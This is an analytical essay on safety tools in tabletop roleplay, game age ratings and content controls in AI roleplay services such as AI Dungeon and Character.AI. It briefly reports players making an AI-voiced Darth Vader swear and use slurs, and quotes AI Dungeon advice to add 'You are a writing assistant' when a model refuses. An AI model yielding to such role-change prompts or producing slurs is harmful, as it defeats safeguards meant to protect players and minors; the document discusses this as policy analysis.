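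One group did much of what the guides recommend. Its members, mostly strangers who met during the Covid pandemic, went through content warnings and discussed what to do if someone approached or crossed a boundary. The game still went badly after the GM invited a friend, favored that friend, and let the friend's character bully the others. The group had agreed on what the story could contain, but the trouble came from how the GM treated the players.

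Even an agreement about content can be too vague. Femia imagines a player who asks for no gore and a GM who loves horror films. When the GM describes an arrow going through an arm and blood running down the sleeve, the player feels ill and betrayed, but the GM doesn't think it counts as gore. Haarman adds that breaking a stated line may itself do harm, because a player who trusted the group with that line can feel violated when the GM forgets it.

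### Far Verona and indirect refusal

The best-documented failure happened in *Far Verona*, a science-fiction roleplaying campaign that the RollPlay channel streamed to thousands of viewers. In the March 24, 2020 episode, the GM, well-known game designer Adam Koebel, had an NPC mechanic take a player's robot character into a back room for repairs. The mechanic made advances, and Koebel closed the episode by narrating a sexual act that the robot had not agreed to. A week later he announced a break in the series, which never returned.

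Klein and Voorhees (2024), in *It's All Fun and Games 'Til Somebody Loses an I*, transcribed parts of the recording and examined them turn by turn, including pauses, gestures and tone of voice. The player, whom they call EE, never says "stop", but she refuses repeatedly. Her character, a robot, answers a compliment with oblivious cheerfulness and goes back to talking about the repairs. As she describes him stepping away, she pushes her own chair back from the computer. Speaking as herself, she says she doesn't think he was ever programmed to respond to romantic attraction. Later the robot says he is not "thirsty", slang for sexual interest that Koebel had used earlier in the episode.

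Klein and Voorhees argue that Koebel understood. After the robot stepped away, for instance, Koebel had the mechanic tremble and mutter about his own stupidity, as a person might after being turned down, and then continued the scene.

They explain the scene with research on ordinary conversation. In 1999, Celia Kitzinger and Hannah Frith criticized the advice to "just say no" to unwanted sex, arguing that people rarely refuse anything so bluntly. Someone who doesn't want to come to dinner will probably say it sounds lovely but she has an early start, and the host will understand. A rule that recognizes only an explicit "no" puts the burden on the person at risk and excuses the other person from understanding refusals he would recognize anywhere else.

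Klein and Voorhees make the same objection to safety tools. Lines and the X-Card depend on explicit refusals, which are as unusual in roleplay as in other conversation. To use a card, EE would have had to step out of character, interrupt a show and overrule the GM in front of an audience. They conclude that a conventional tool would probably have been useless to her.

Before the robot went off with the mechanic, the players had even agreed that he would call "help" if he was in danger. But this signal was between the characters, for danger in the story. The robot did not understand what was about to happen, so he had no reason to call for help, and EE had no code word for herself.

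Koebel, by contrast, said in the video announcing the break that the right protocols could have prevented the situation. He said he regretted not discussing lines, veils and other safety measures before the campaign, as the group normally did.

The group had set up no safety tool, so the case cannot show whether one would have worked. A line against sexual content, agreed months earlier, would not have required EE to refuse under pressure. Any player can tap an X-Card, including the one who rolled her eyes and shook her head while the mechanic talked. A tap would also have been harder to play along with than a joke, because it has no meaning inside the story. On the other hand, EE had recently told Koebel that she wanted her character to be able to say no to more people. That was close to an explicit boundary, and it didn't protect her. Klein and Voorhees make a strong case that it was hard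 for her to refuse openly, but their case that a tool would have made no difference is weaker.

Some larp communities have tried to shift responsibility away from the player who would have to refuse. Bowman and Hugaas summarize a history by Mochocki (2020). Around 2010, larpers expected the person on the receiving end to say when something was too much. By about 2014 they were encouraging players to check on one another, and from 2016 they made whoever starts an action responsible for it. Bowman and Hugaas think the real history was messier. Under the 2016 rule, Koebel would have had to ask EE before the mechanic made his first advance, and she would not have needed to find a way to stop him.

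A player alone with an AI character would escape some of the pressure on EE, since she would have no audience and no friendship to protect. She might still refuse indirectly out of habit. If her adventurer offers to check on the horses while the cultist is being tortured, a friend might guess that she has had enough, but software that treats only a button or the word "stop" as a refusal would continue the scene.

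### When talking about limits causes trouble

Stavropoulos has his own doubts about asking people for their limits. He respects lines but does not use them, partly because he has often seen the person who drew a line bring that content into the game. He suspects talking about a topic keeps it on people's minds. The player in the comedy game who broke her own line had only worded it too broadly, but Stavropoulos thinks people may also not know what they want or why they do what they do. Another group came up with something creepy involving clowns and snakes when asked what they wanted to avoid, which gave the evening a strange mood before anyone started playing.

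No list of triggers can be complete. Stavropoulos's guide names several dozen common ones, from torture and kidnapping to slime, feet and reading aloud, but it leaves out the snowstorms that affect him. The X-Card is meant for triggers that no one listed, but it can only work after the content has appeared, which he concedes is sometimes too late.

A safety tool may also encourage people to take more risks, as a climber might attempt a harder route with a rope. Stavropoulos has rarely seen the X-Card do this, but Bowman and Hugaas report a similar effect as an argument for safety tools: introducing something like the OK check-in can make players braver even if they never use it. This is what Ines wants if it helps her try a frightening scene because she knows she can stop it. But Tom might also describe the poker more vividly because he assumes Ines will tap the card, which makes her responsible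 for restraining him.

Stavropoulos has plenty of experience with the X-Card, but all of it comes from games he attended, and players may behave better when the card's inventor is present.

### Experiments on content warnings

The closest controlled evidence comes from psychological studies of trigger warnings, which are notices that upsetting material is coming. A GM who says before the first session that the campaign may involve torture is giving this kind of warning.

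In *Helping or Harming?*, Jones, Bellet and McNally (2020) randomly assigned 451 trauma survivors to read literary passages with or without trigger warnings. They found no evidence that the warnings helped, even when a passage matched the reader's own trauma. The warnings also seemed to strengthen people's view of their trauma as central to who they were. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes*, Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the existing experiments. They found that warnings reliably made people feel worse while they waited for the material but did not change how they responded to it. Warnings did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some circumstances made them more likely to view it.

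Bowman and Hugaas call studies such as the 2020 experiment problematic in their methods and their assumptions about knowledge, but leave the detailed critique for another time.

If the results carry over to roleplaying, a GM who announces a torture scene in advance is unlikely to make it less upsetting. The uneasy wait also recalls the clowns and snakes. A warning can keep someone away from a game only if she is willing to miss it, and many of Femia's players were not.

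The experiments tested warnings without the negotiation that is supposed to follow them, so they provide much less evidence about the rest of the practice. A person reading a set passage cannot change it. At session zero, a player who hears that torture may come up can ask the GM to leave it out, and if the GM agrees, the player never has to face it. The experiments also did not test a way to stop halfway through, or the presence of friends who would notice a reader's distress.

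Warnings also matter for consent, because players cannot agree to a game if nobody tells them what may be in it. Even a warning that doesn't reduce distress could help a few people make a better decision about whether to play.

### The talk before the card

Defenders of the tools can accept most of these criticisms. Stavropoulos never claimed that the X-Card makes a game completely safe, and he warns against treating it as permission to stop worrying about other people. The host of the podcast Dice Exploder introduced a 2025 conversation with Bowman by saying that no tool can guarantee safety and that building a good community matters at least as much.

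Defenders of the X-Card reply that critics focus too much on the card and overlook the value of the talk that introduces it. Some people think of roleplaying as a video game in which they can do anything they imagine. Stavropoulos uses the talk to explain that at a table they can do only what the rest of the group will tolerate. Players who have just heard that the people matter more than the game may avoid trouble on their own, so the card can help even if nobody touches it.

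A commenter in the EN World thread *Have You Used The X Card Or Seen It Used In Person?* compares this to an episode of *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air* in which Will writes test answers on his shoes, then finds he doesn't need to cheat because writing them down taught him the material. In another forum thread, *Did anyone here use the X-card system?*, a player argues that people hesitate to speak up mainly because they fear resentment or a slow, questioning response. The player says that a group's promise to react quickly and kindly removes most of that barrier, and that the card then helps mainly when someone is too shocked to speak.

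This partly answers Klein and Voorhees. A talk could make an explicit refusal less embarrassing and remind everyone to listen for indirect ones. But *Far Verona* shows the limits of this answer. Koebel knew the tools, normally discussed them at the start of a campaign and was playing with friends. If the talk works by teaching people to put each other first, he had already taught that lesson many times.

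It also makes the card difficult to evaluate by counting how often people tap it. An evening without a tap could mean that the talk worked, that nothing upsetting came up, or that somebody sat through a horrible scene in silence. Haarman compares safety tools to scaffolding, because builders sometimes work safely without it and sometimes have accidents with it.

Conventions could separate these possibilities fairly easily. Organizers could randomly assign tables of strangers to play with the talk and the card, with the talk alone, or with only the usual announcement of the game's contents. Afterwards they could ask every player in private, including anyone who left early, whether something had gone too far and whether they had felt able to stop it. If the tables with only the talk did as well as those with both, software designers who copied only the card, as a button, would have copied the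 wrong part.

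## Can age ratings cover dialogue that is written during play?

A player has to use a safety tool during the game, perhaps in front of friends. An age rating spares her that, because somebody has examined the game before she buys it. This only works if the content already exists and the publisher can disclose it, whereas an AI character makes up its lines during play. But rating bodies have long had to deal with online conversations between players, which they cannot inspect either. In 2026, Europe's main rating body also began to set ages partly by what a game lets people do.

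### From questionnaire to label

The video game industry founded the ESRB in 1994. Ratings are voluntary, but large publishers have little choice because every console maker requires them, according to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

ESRB's *Ratings Process* requires the publisher of a boxed game to submit a questionnaire and a video of typical play that includes the most extreme content. The questionnaire covers violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant content, along with its context, the game's rewards and how much control the player has. Publishers must also disclose relevant material in the game's files that players cannot reach.

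At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a label with three parts. The rating category is an age band: Everyone, Everyone 10+, Teen, Mature 17+ or Adults Only 18+. Content descriptors list material that may have led to that category or might concern a buyer, such as blood and gore. Interactive elements identify features such as purchases or contact with other players. The ESRB checks the recommendation, sometimes against its ratings of similar games. The publisher can then accept the result or change the game and resubmit it.

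The ESRB explains that its raters do not play a game before rating it because many games last more than 50 hours and can unfold differently depending on what the player does. Testers play some games after release, and a publisher that failed to disclose relevant content can be fined up to $1 million.

Pan-European Game Information (PEGI) has rated games since 2003 and operates in about 40 countries. It uses five age ratings (3, 7, 12, 16 and 18) and eight content descriptors. The process begins with a questionnaire, and software turns the answers into a provisional rating. The publisher then submits the game. The Dutch institute NICAM reviews provisional ratings of 3 and 7, a British board reviews the rest, and either can change the rating before release. Staff at both bodies play the games, according to the minutes of a briefing for child-safety organizations (Better Internet for Kids, *Online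 meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026*, 2026).

The most serious offence under PEGI's code of conduct is failing to disclose significant content, either deliberately or through gross negligence. The fine is €100,000 to €250,000 for a first breach and rises to €500,000 for a third.

Neither procedure could keep up with app stores. PEGI once issued about 1,500 licenses a year, and by 2026 it was issuing that many a day. Rating bodies including the ESRB and PEGI founded the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) in 2013, and its system can handle this volume. A developer submitting a game to a participating store, such as Google Play, fills out one questionnaire, and algorithms apply each body's standards to the answers. The same game might be rated Teen in the United States and PEGI 16 in France. According to IARC's *FAQs*, the ratings appear immediately, and no rating body looks at the product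 first. Staff later check some games, which they find through keyword searches, download charts and complaints, and can quickly correct a wrong rating in every participating store.

An IARC rating therefore starts as the developer's own description of the game. In his office's *Letter to Google re app age limits* (2026), US Senator Ossoff asked Google how it approves these ratings and what part developer self-reporting plays.

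### Content that nobody can disclose

In all three procedures, someone who knows what the game contains first declares its content. Larian could have filmed every option in the interrogation scene of *Baldur's Gate 3* because its staff had made them all.

Age ratings cope with only one kind of unpredictable play, the kind the ESRB describes when it remarks on the many ways a game can unfold. A conventional game's scenes can occur in more orders than anyone could watch, but its makers wrote each scene and know which is the worst. With an AI cultist, the studio doesn't know what the worst line will be. It can film its testers' conversations, but the most extreme reply may come months after release, when a player tries something that no tester thought of.

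In 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to *Fortnite*, which is rated PEGI 12. The character talked with players using Google's Gemini model and a synthetic version of the actor James Earl Jones's voice. Players got him to swear and utter racial slurs almost immediately, according to *AI Companion Legislation in the United States* (Irvin, Bhargava and Knox, 2026). Epic could hardly have listed those lines on a rating form beforehand, because the model generated them during play.

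PEGI's penalties do not fit such a case well. They depend on whether a publisher hid content or overlooked it through negligence, and a genuine mistake does not count as gross negligence. A studio that tested its character carefully and still missed something has not hidden anything, but a studio that barely tested it could also say it did not know, unless the rules specify how much testing a publisher must do.

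### Notices for what strangers say

Rating bodies faced a milder version of this problem when games went online. The ESRB responded with notices such as "Users Interact", which appears on *Baldur's Gate 3*. According to ESRB's *Rating Categories*, it covers any "unfiltered/uncensored user-generated content", not just chat. "Unrestricted Internet" covers games that let players browse the web, and another notice covers songs that players stream or download, which the ESRB has not rated. Interactive elements do not affect the age category, so a game rated Everyone can connect a seven-year-old to a stranger who swears.

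PEGI's code also leaves player chat and player-made content out of the rating, but it imposes duties on publishers instead. They must ban harmful behavior in their terms of service, give players an easy way to report it, and act quickly on reports. PEGI can check that a game has a report button without knowing what players will type. Publishers must also take all reasonably practicable precautions to protect children from unsuitable material that other players introduce.

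An AI character falls between the two kinds of content. Its lines are as unpredictable as a stranger's, but the studio chose the model, wrote the standing instructions and set the filters. The label "Users Interact" would be misleading on a single-player game whose only other speaker is software, and it would let the studio treat its own character's lines as somebody else's.

### Rating what a game lets people do

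On June 1, 2026, PEGI began applying four "interactive risk categories" to newly submitted games. In Gamereactor's interview *PEGI explains its "biggest update yet"*, PEGI's head of operations, Jennifer Wacrenier, called this the biggest update it had ever done. Committees of academics, youth-protection specialists and officials had spent 18 months on it. The ages in the table are minimums, and violence or sex can still raise a rating.

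| Category | What the game has | Default age |
|---|---|---|
| **In-game purchases** | Offers limited by time or quantity | 12, or 7 if spending is off by default |
| | Tradable blockchain items that players need in order to play | 18 |
| **Paid random items** | Loot boxes, card packs and other purchases with unknown contents | 16; social casino games may get 18 |
| **Play-by-appointment** | Rewards for coming back, such as daily quests | 7 |
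| | Loss of content or progress for staying away | 12 |
| **Safe online gameplay** | Communication with no blocking or reporting | 18 |

PEGI is introducing the same criteria gradually through IARC's questionnaire, and planned to start reclassifying some existing games on October 1.

Two of these rules could help with AI characters because neither requires anyone to predict content. The first lowers a game's age rating from 12 to 7 if spending is off by default and a parent has to turn it on, which tabletop groups would call opt-in. PEGI is rating the game partly by its default setting, so the protection applies even if a parent never opens the menu.

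Under the second rule, PEGI gives an 18 rating to games that let people communicate without any way to block or report one another. The rating depends on whether those tools exist, regardless of what players say. The rule may rarely apply, though. According to the law firm Reed Smith, PEGI's director general, Dirk Bosmans, called it "a line in the sand" and noted that console makers would probably reject such a game anyway and that it would break Britain's Online Safety Act.

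Germany's rating body, the Unterhaltungssoftware Selbstkontrolle (USK), adopted similar criteria in January 2023. At least one of them has applied to about 30% of the games submitted since then, and about a third of those games received a higher age rating as a result, according to Bird & Bird's *PEGI age rating classification update*. The change therefore raised the rating of roughly one game in ten. The reward for safer defaults has had much less effect. In two years, the USK saw only one game switch spending off by default to earn a lower rating.

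The ESRB declined to follow PEGI on loot boxes. Carcasole reports in *The ESRB Won't Follow PEGI in New Ratings Rules Over Loot Boxes* that an ESRB spokesperson said parents want notice of such features, but "it could be confusing" if anything besides content affected the age rating. The football series *EA Sports FC*, which sells random packs of player cards, will probably move from PEGI 3 to PEGI 16 in Europe and stay at Everyone in North America.

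The ESRB has a point, because a parent who sees a 16 rating on a football game may wonder whether it contains violence or sex. But consoles let parents block games by age, so a limit set at 12 stops a PEGI 16 game automatically, whereas a notice about loot boxes protects a child only if an adult sees it. Rating bodies will face the same choice with AI characters. If they mention AI characters only in a notice, parental controls that filter by age will not block a game because of them.

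### Whether rating bodies ask about AI characters

By late 2026, none of the four bodies had published a category, descriptor or notice for AI-generated dialogue. The ESRB's guide lists five interactive elements, which cover purchases, random purchases, contact between users, location sharing and internet access. The slides for PEGI's June briefing (PEGI, 2026) set out the four new risk categories without mentioning AI. Wacrenier described the communication rule as concerning tools to "block or mute another player", which suggests that the rule does not cover chat with software.

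The USK similarly examines risks such as chats with other players, uncontrolled purchases, gambling-like mechanics and location data, according to the German industry association game (2026). IARC is harder to judge, because developers can see its questionnaire only while submitting a game to a store. IARC's public summary of its interactive elements doesn't mention AI, but the questionnaire could contain a question about it.

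The ordinary rating criteria still apply to AI characters. A publisher that knows its cultist character swears has to declare the swearing, whether a person or an AI wrote the lines. The law firm Härting likewise warns in *AI bots in online games* that AI behavior unsuitable for minors can raise a game's USK rating in Germany. However, the criteria have no way to deal with a publisher that does not know what its character will say.

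German officials may be moving toward an approach close to PEGI's new one. *Ergebnisdokumentation Zukunftswerkstatt*, which reports the results of a workshop held by the federal agency for protecting children in the media (BzKJ), recommends looking at what functions a chatbot or AI companion offers and how people use them, since these products differ so much. The document is not a rating rule.

### What the stores require

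PEGI names Apple's iOS and Steam, Valve's PC game store, as big gaps in its coverage. Both platforms have rules that apply to AI characters more directly than any rating body's rules do.

Valve's *Content Survey* requires developers to say whether their game uses generative AI, and separates material made in advance from material that AI generates while the game runs. Valve reviews material made in advance like any other content. For material generated during play, developers also have to describe the guardrails that stop the AI from producing anything illegal. Valve compares the developer's answers with the game before release, and players can report problems afterwards. Valve refuses to sell games in which AI generates adults-only sexual content during play, because it sees substantial risks involving the law and customers' expectations.

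Valve asks about guardrails because its reviewers cannot check live dialogue as they check a script, and no other store admits this as clearly. But the extra question covers only illegal content. If a cultist describes legal but revolting injuries, that falls under the survey's general section on mature content. There the developer has to disclose whatever players "may encounter", which could be nearly anything with an AI character.

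Apple sets its own age ratings, from 4+ to 18+, and calculates them from developers' answers to a questionnaire. It told developers to answer a new version by January 31, 2026, and to count every feature, "including AI assistants and chatbot functionality", when they estimate how often sensitive content appears, 9to5Mac reported. Apple's *Age ratings values and definitions* puts romantic or sexual virtual companions in an 18+ category, "whether scripted or generated".

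The questionnaire also covers in-app controls, meaning parental controls and age assurance, which is any method of confirming a user's age. Apple's App Store listing in Germany for *Character AI*, a service where people chat with AI characters, gives the app an 18+ rating. The listing declares both kinds of control and describes profanity, horror, sexual content and several other themes as "infrequent", which is a forecast about conversations users have not had yet. According to the listing, some content might deserve a higher rating, but the developer manages access to it. None of the listed themes would lead to more than a 13+ under Apple's definitions, so the 18+ seems to rest on something else, which the listing doesn't explain.

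Google Play gets its age ratings from IARC and covers AI in a separate policy. *AI-Generated Content* applies to apps in which talking to a chatbot is a central feature, and requires them to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Like PEGI's rule on communication, this policy regulates the remedy offered to users. But a report helps later users more than the person who has just read the reply. A player upset by the burning poker needs to stop the scene, which a report button does not do.

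### What parents do with ratings

A label helps only if people use it, and most parents say they do. ESRB's *Ratings* page cites a 2025 survey by Hart Research in which 83% of parents whose children play video games knew the ratings and 77% regularly checked them before buying. It also cites the US Federal Trade Commission's finding that shops turned away 87% of under-17s who tried to buy an M-rated game.

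PEGI presented a survey of 5,114 parents and guardians of children who play. About four in five recognized its age icons. Of the parents who answered a follow-up question about using them, half said they had used the labels and always followed them, and another quarter said they had used them but did not always follow them. These answers are self-reported, and both rating bodies have an interest in showing that people rely on their labels. The shop figure is better evidence because it records what happened at the till, but children can download free games without going through a shop assistant.

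PEGI also asked who should decide what a child may play:

| Parents' preference | Share of 5,114 |
|---|---|
| The parent has the final say | 52% |
| An outside body may decide if the parent can override it | 23% |
| An outside body may decide, with no override | 11% |
| Don't know or prefer not to say | 14% |

Three-quarters therefore want to keep control, and only about one in nine would accept a restriction they could not change. But the question was about restrictions on video games in general, and a parent who wants to overrule a PEGI 16 may feel differently about a chatbot that flirts with children. It also concerned adults deciding for their children, so it is weak evidence of whether adults want to set limits for themselves.

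Parents who want the final say do not always use it, so default settings matter most in homes where nobody changes them. In the same survey, 30% of parents controlled their child's contact with strangers through game settings or parental tools, while 45% discussed appropriate behavior with the child. At the June briefing, PEGI acknowledged that such tools need an active parent and that not all parents are engaged.

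### What a rating could certify for an AI character

A rating body could certify how an AI character behaved in tests, its default settings, and what the player can do when something goes wrong, but it cannot certify the character's lines. For the interrogation game, the claims might look like this, with invented figures.

| Claim | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested range** | With gore off, testers got a graphic injury in 4 of 3,000 attempts | Repeat the attempts |
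| **Defaults** | Gore is off until an adult account turns it on | Install the game and look |
| **Controls** | A stop button ends the scene at once | Press it mid-scene |

Defaults and controls would be easy to rate, because PEGI already examines both for spending and chat, and its staff could add AI characters to those checks without inventing a new method. PEGI could offer a lower age rating to a game whose violent dialogue is off by default, and give an 18 to a game whose players can neither stop nor report the AI character. The USK's single success is a reason to doubt that studios would change their defaults to get a lower rating, but switching off gore probably costs a studio less than switching off spending, which loses it money every day.

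The tested range is harder because tests cannot rule out rare failures. If a character passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, that is one in 1,000. A game that hosts 100,000 conversations a day could then produce 100 failures a day and still be consistent with its test results. This estimate also assumes that testers behave like players, and some players deliberately try to cause failures, as the people who made Darth Vader swear did.

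So a label should give a rate and the test conditions rather than promise that something will never happen. Some laws already require that promise. Connecticut's 2026 rules on AI companions exempt a video game's chatbot only if, among other conditions, it "cannot" discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Irvin and colleagues read "cannot" as requiring technical guardrails, not just a written policy. A studio can build those guardrails, but no number of test conversations can prove that a language model cannot do something.

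Rating bodies would also have to decide how often generated dialogue may exceed a rating's limits. Apple's form already makes developers judge frequency roughly, by choosing between "infrequent" and "frequent". Studios and rating bodies could sensibly divide the work along the lines the ESRB already uses. The studio would run thousands of conversations, including deliberate attempts to break the limits, and submit the logs with the worst results marked. The rating body would then repeat a sample of the conversations and test again after release.

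The results would go out of date quickly because, unlike a printed game, a character's dialogue can change after it is rated if the studio or its supplier replaces the underlying model overnight. The existing rules offer a starting point. PEGI can fine publishers that fail to submit changes affecting a rating, and Microsoft's *Age ratings* guide requires developers to retake the IARC questionnaire when a game's content changes. Both rules would have to treat a new model as new content, even when the studio has changed nothing else in the game.

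Testing could make a label accurate for the average player, but it would not tailor the label to each player. A PEGI 16 rating cannot help an adult who dreads snowstorms, though a certified stop button might. An 18 rating also does not protect third parties, such as the people who drink from the poisoned well. Valve's question about illegal content is more useful for protecting them because it applies to every live-generated game on Steam, regardless of the player's age.

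## What content controls do AI roleplay services offer?

An AI roleplay service can let each adult decide what the software may write for them, whereas an age rating is the same for everyone who buys a game. AI Dungeon, a text game in which a language model acts as game master, has been trying to offer this choice for longer than most services. Its maker, Latitude, first used a filter that players could not adjust, then an on-off switch, then a setting with three levels, and has written frankly about what went wrong.

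### The revolt of 2021

Latitude, a Utah startup, launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 using OpenAI's text-generation technology, according to *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021). Players typed an action or a line of dialogue, and the software wrote what happened next.

In early 2021, Latitude, which makes AI Dungeon, learned that some players were publishing stories about the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, then its only supplier of language models, prohibited such content. Latitude later explained in *OpenAI and Filters* that it agreed with the ban but had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. It feared that OpenAI would cut it off, so it rushed out its own filter.

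The test began unannounced on April 26, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. Players of sexual stories began seeing the error "The AI doesn't know what to say". Others complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning, according to Simonite's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Even a much better filter would have produced many false alarms. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests break the rule, and that a filter catches 95 of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It will flag 999 acceptable requests, more than ten for every violation it catches. These figures are invented, but false alarms pile up in the same way whenever the forbidden content is rare.

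These errors had serious consequences because Latitude let the software ban people automatically. Latitude later admitted that it had banned some players by mistake. Some had not written the offending text. Players discovered unsafe material in the data that Latitude had used to adapt the model to its game. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, then found that OpenAI's underlying model contained unsafe data too. The software could therefore introduce a forbidden subject by itself and get the player banned for it.

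Players were as angry about the loss of privacy as about the false alarms. OpenAI's policy required Latitude's staff to read flagged stories, which players had thought were private. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* quoted a researcher's estimate that almost half of the users were involved with "NSFW" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexually explicit) stories. The researcher observed that people who had written freely now had to consider whether each input was appropriate.

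Then somebody posted roughly 100 excerpts from players' private stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces the leak to a contractor who was labeling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content about children. Latitude had not known that OpenAI was sharing the stories. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, who may have typed real names and places into an adventure.

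Latitude stopped reading flagged stories in August 2021. That month it also agreed with OpenAI that requests that triggered OpenAI's filter would no longer block play and would instead go to one of Latitude's own models, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021).

The company later changed its main supplier and adopted what it calls the Walls Approach, which restricts what the AI writes instead of punishing players for what they type. According to AI Dungeon's *How does content moderation work?*, players no longer face flags, suspensions or bans for anything in private single-player games. The only wall that applies at every setting blocks content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.

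That filter still makes mistakes, and a player who thinks it has made one can press a button and carry on, so the wall is less strict than its name suggests. AI Dungeon says in its settings guide that pressing the button sends the story for anonymous review, but promises in its moderation guide that humans never review cases in which the AI hits the boundary. These statements can both be true if the review is automatic, or if pressing the button counts as permission, since AI Dungeon elsewhere allows staff to read what players choose to submit as feedback. After 2021, though, players deserve a clearer answer about who might read their stories.

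### From Safe Mode to three levels

The wall doesn't help an adult who simply dislikes gore. AI Dungeon used to offer a switch called Safe Mode for such players, but they still ran into uncomfortable scenes with it on. AI Dungeon admits that judging the safety of AI-written text is hard and that it had not done it well. It replaced the switch with three levels and had another company, Hive, do the judging.

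| Level | Film rating it resembles | What the AI may write |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | PG | No sexual, hateful, violent or triggering content |
| **Moderate** | PG-13 | A reduced amount of such content |
| **Mature** | R | Mature, violent and triggering content without limits, once the player confirms being 18 or over |

The setting starts at Safe and applies to every adventure on the account. Each time the player acts, the model drafts a reply, and Latitude sends it to Hive's classifier, a program that scores the text for safety. If the score meets the threshold for the player's level, the reply appears. If it doesn't, the game supplies a different draft or tells the player there was a problem.

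Latitude generates several drafts for each turn so that at least one is likely to pass. If each draft had a 20% chance of failing, three drafts would all fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) if their failures were independent, but in practice they are not. When a player has just put a poker in the fire, for example, every draft will probably involve burning someone. Extra drafts therefore help more when the problem is a stray gruesome detail than when it is the whole scene.

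The classifier checks what the model has written, so the setting does not depend on the model following content limits, which language models do unreliably. The drawback is that a second company, Hive, receives the text. Latitude states that Hive deletes it immediately and does not train on it.

Choosing Mature doesn't guarantee a mature story either, because the model's developer may have trained it to refuse, and the player's setting can't remove that limit. An older guide, Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?*, warned that ChatGPT would work only at Safe or Moderate. The later settings guide advises players who get an apology instead of a story to try again, switch models, or add an instruction such as "You are a writing assistant".

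AI Dungeon's levels also raise and lower sex, hatred, violence and "triggering" content together. Ines, the player who stopped the torture scene, wanted to keep the sword fights, but with these levels she would have to give up much of the combat to avoid the torture.

AI Dungeon once had a feature closer to a line, which let players list words the AI should not use. It worked badly, and Latitude dropped it. Language models write in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. To ban a word, Latitude had to convert it into tokens and make the model less likely to choose them, and many newer models don't support this adjustment. Even a perfect version would ban words rather than topics. If Ines listed "spider" because she fears spiders, the AI could still describe "something with eight legs" dropping from the ceiling, which a friend who knew about her fear would avoid.

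Latitude now recommends AI Instructions, in which the player tells the model in ordinary language what to avoid. Instructions can describe a topic or ask for a veil, but no separate program checks whether the model follows them.

### One setting for playing and another for browsing

AI Dungeon's players also publish scenarios, or starting situations for others to play. A separate search filter controls which scenarios a player sees. Its categories are Everyone, Teen, Mature and Unrated (for explicit content), and the default is Teen. Latitude keeps the two settings apart because some players like to create explicit stories for themselves but don't want to come across other people's.

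In AI Dungeon, a player's safety setting and a scenario's content rating do not affect each other during play. A player on Safe can open a scenario rated Mature, and the AI will leave out the content that earned the rating. An AI also rates each scenario before publication, and a creator who disagrees can request a human review. Under AI Dungeon's community guidelines, a scenario that offers several choices takes the rating of its highest-rated choice.

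Latitude does this differently on Voyage, another of its platforms. The *Voyage Community Guidelines* base a world's rating on its overall tone, not on any single moment. They match the ratings to those of the ESRB and PEGI, so Teen, for example, corresponds to the ESRB's Teen and PEGI 12. They prohibit publishing explicit sexual content, although Latitude doesn't moderate private worlds except to enforce the wall about children. The guidelines also state that "content ratings do not limit what can happen" in a player's own saved game.

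Latitude reserves age ratings for scenarios that players publish and uses something more like a tabletop agreement for private play. This division makes sense because only published scenarios have a fixed text to rate.

### Character.AI and the companion apps

Character.AI hosts millions of characters that users have made for one another. A creator writes a name and a greeting, and can add a longer description and definition (Kieserman, Mai, et al., 2026, *Caught in a Mafia Romance*). The description can set the tone, but other people who chat with the character must accept whatever its creator wrote.

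During a chat, users mostly set limits by changing the text. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found Reddit posts in which users described swiping for a different reply, editing the one they got, or deleting messages. One person recommended telling the character to stop, then deleting that message so the story still read smoothly. This combines an X-Card with a rewind, except that the user has to fix the scene alone.

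Browsing filters are more standard. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) examined 16 services, including Character.AI, JanitorAI and SpicyChat. Most ask new users which gender of character they want to see and whether to hide characters made for adult content. Some also let users choose the underlying model and adjust the variety and length of its replies, while others don't give users access to these settings.

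Replika has no catalogue to filter because each user has one lasting companion. People can still choose a service whose limits suit them. A man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) was drawn to Kindroid because it could create explicit images, which he said Replika and another app, Nomi, could not. He could loosen that restriction only by changing apps.

| Control | Example | Closest tabletop tool | Main difference |
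|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety level** | AI Dungeon | Line | One level covers sex, hatred and violence together |
| **Written instructions** | AI Dungeon, Character.AI | Line or veil | The model may not follow them |
| **Swiping, editing, deleting** | Character.AI | X-Card and rewind | The user repairs the scene alone |
| **Browsing filter** | AI Dungeon, most of the 16 services | Content advisory | It affects which stories she finds, not what happens in them |

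Most of the tabletop tools missing from the table depend on another person's attention. These controls include no check on how the user is doing, like the OK check-in, and no invitation to talk afterwards about a scene that went too far. Users can fill in a settings page before play, but they miss the chance a session zero gives players to learn what they want by hearing what others want.

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to a check-in, though for a different purpose. For a week, 102 adults used a roleplay service that the researchers had modeled on Character.AI. Three times a day, the chat interrupted them with a short survey in which they reported their mood by choosing an emoji. They completed 2,142 surveys, exactly three a day for each participant. The researchers paid them, and their answers did not change the story, so the study doesn't show that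 a check-in would protect anyone. It suggests, though, that a brief question in the middle of a roleplay need not be hard to answer.

Deng and colleagues found that participants who began the study with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety showed less stable patterns of risky conversation over time, and concluded that unchanging safeguards suit such users poorly. A tabletop group can notice that a friend is having a bad week and go easier on her, whereas a safety level stays the same until the user changes it.

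### When "stop" does not work

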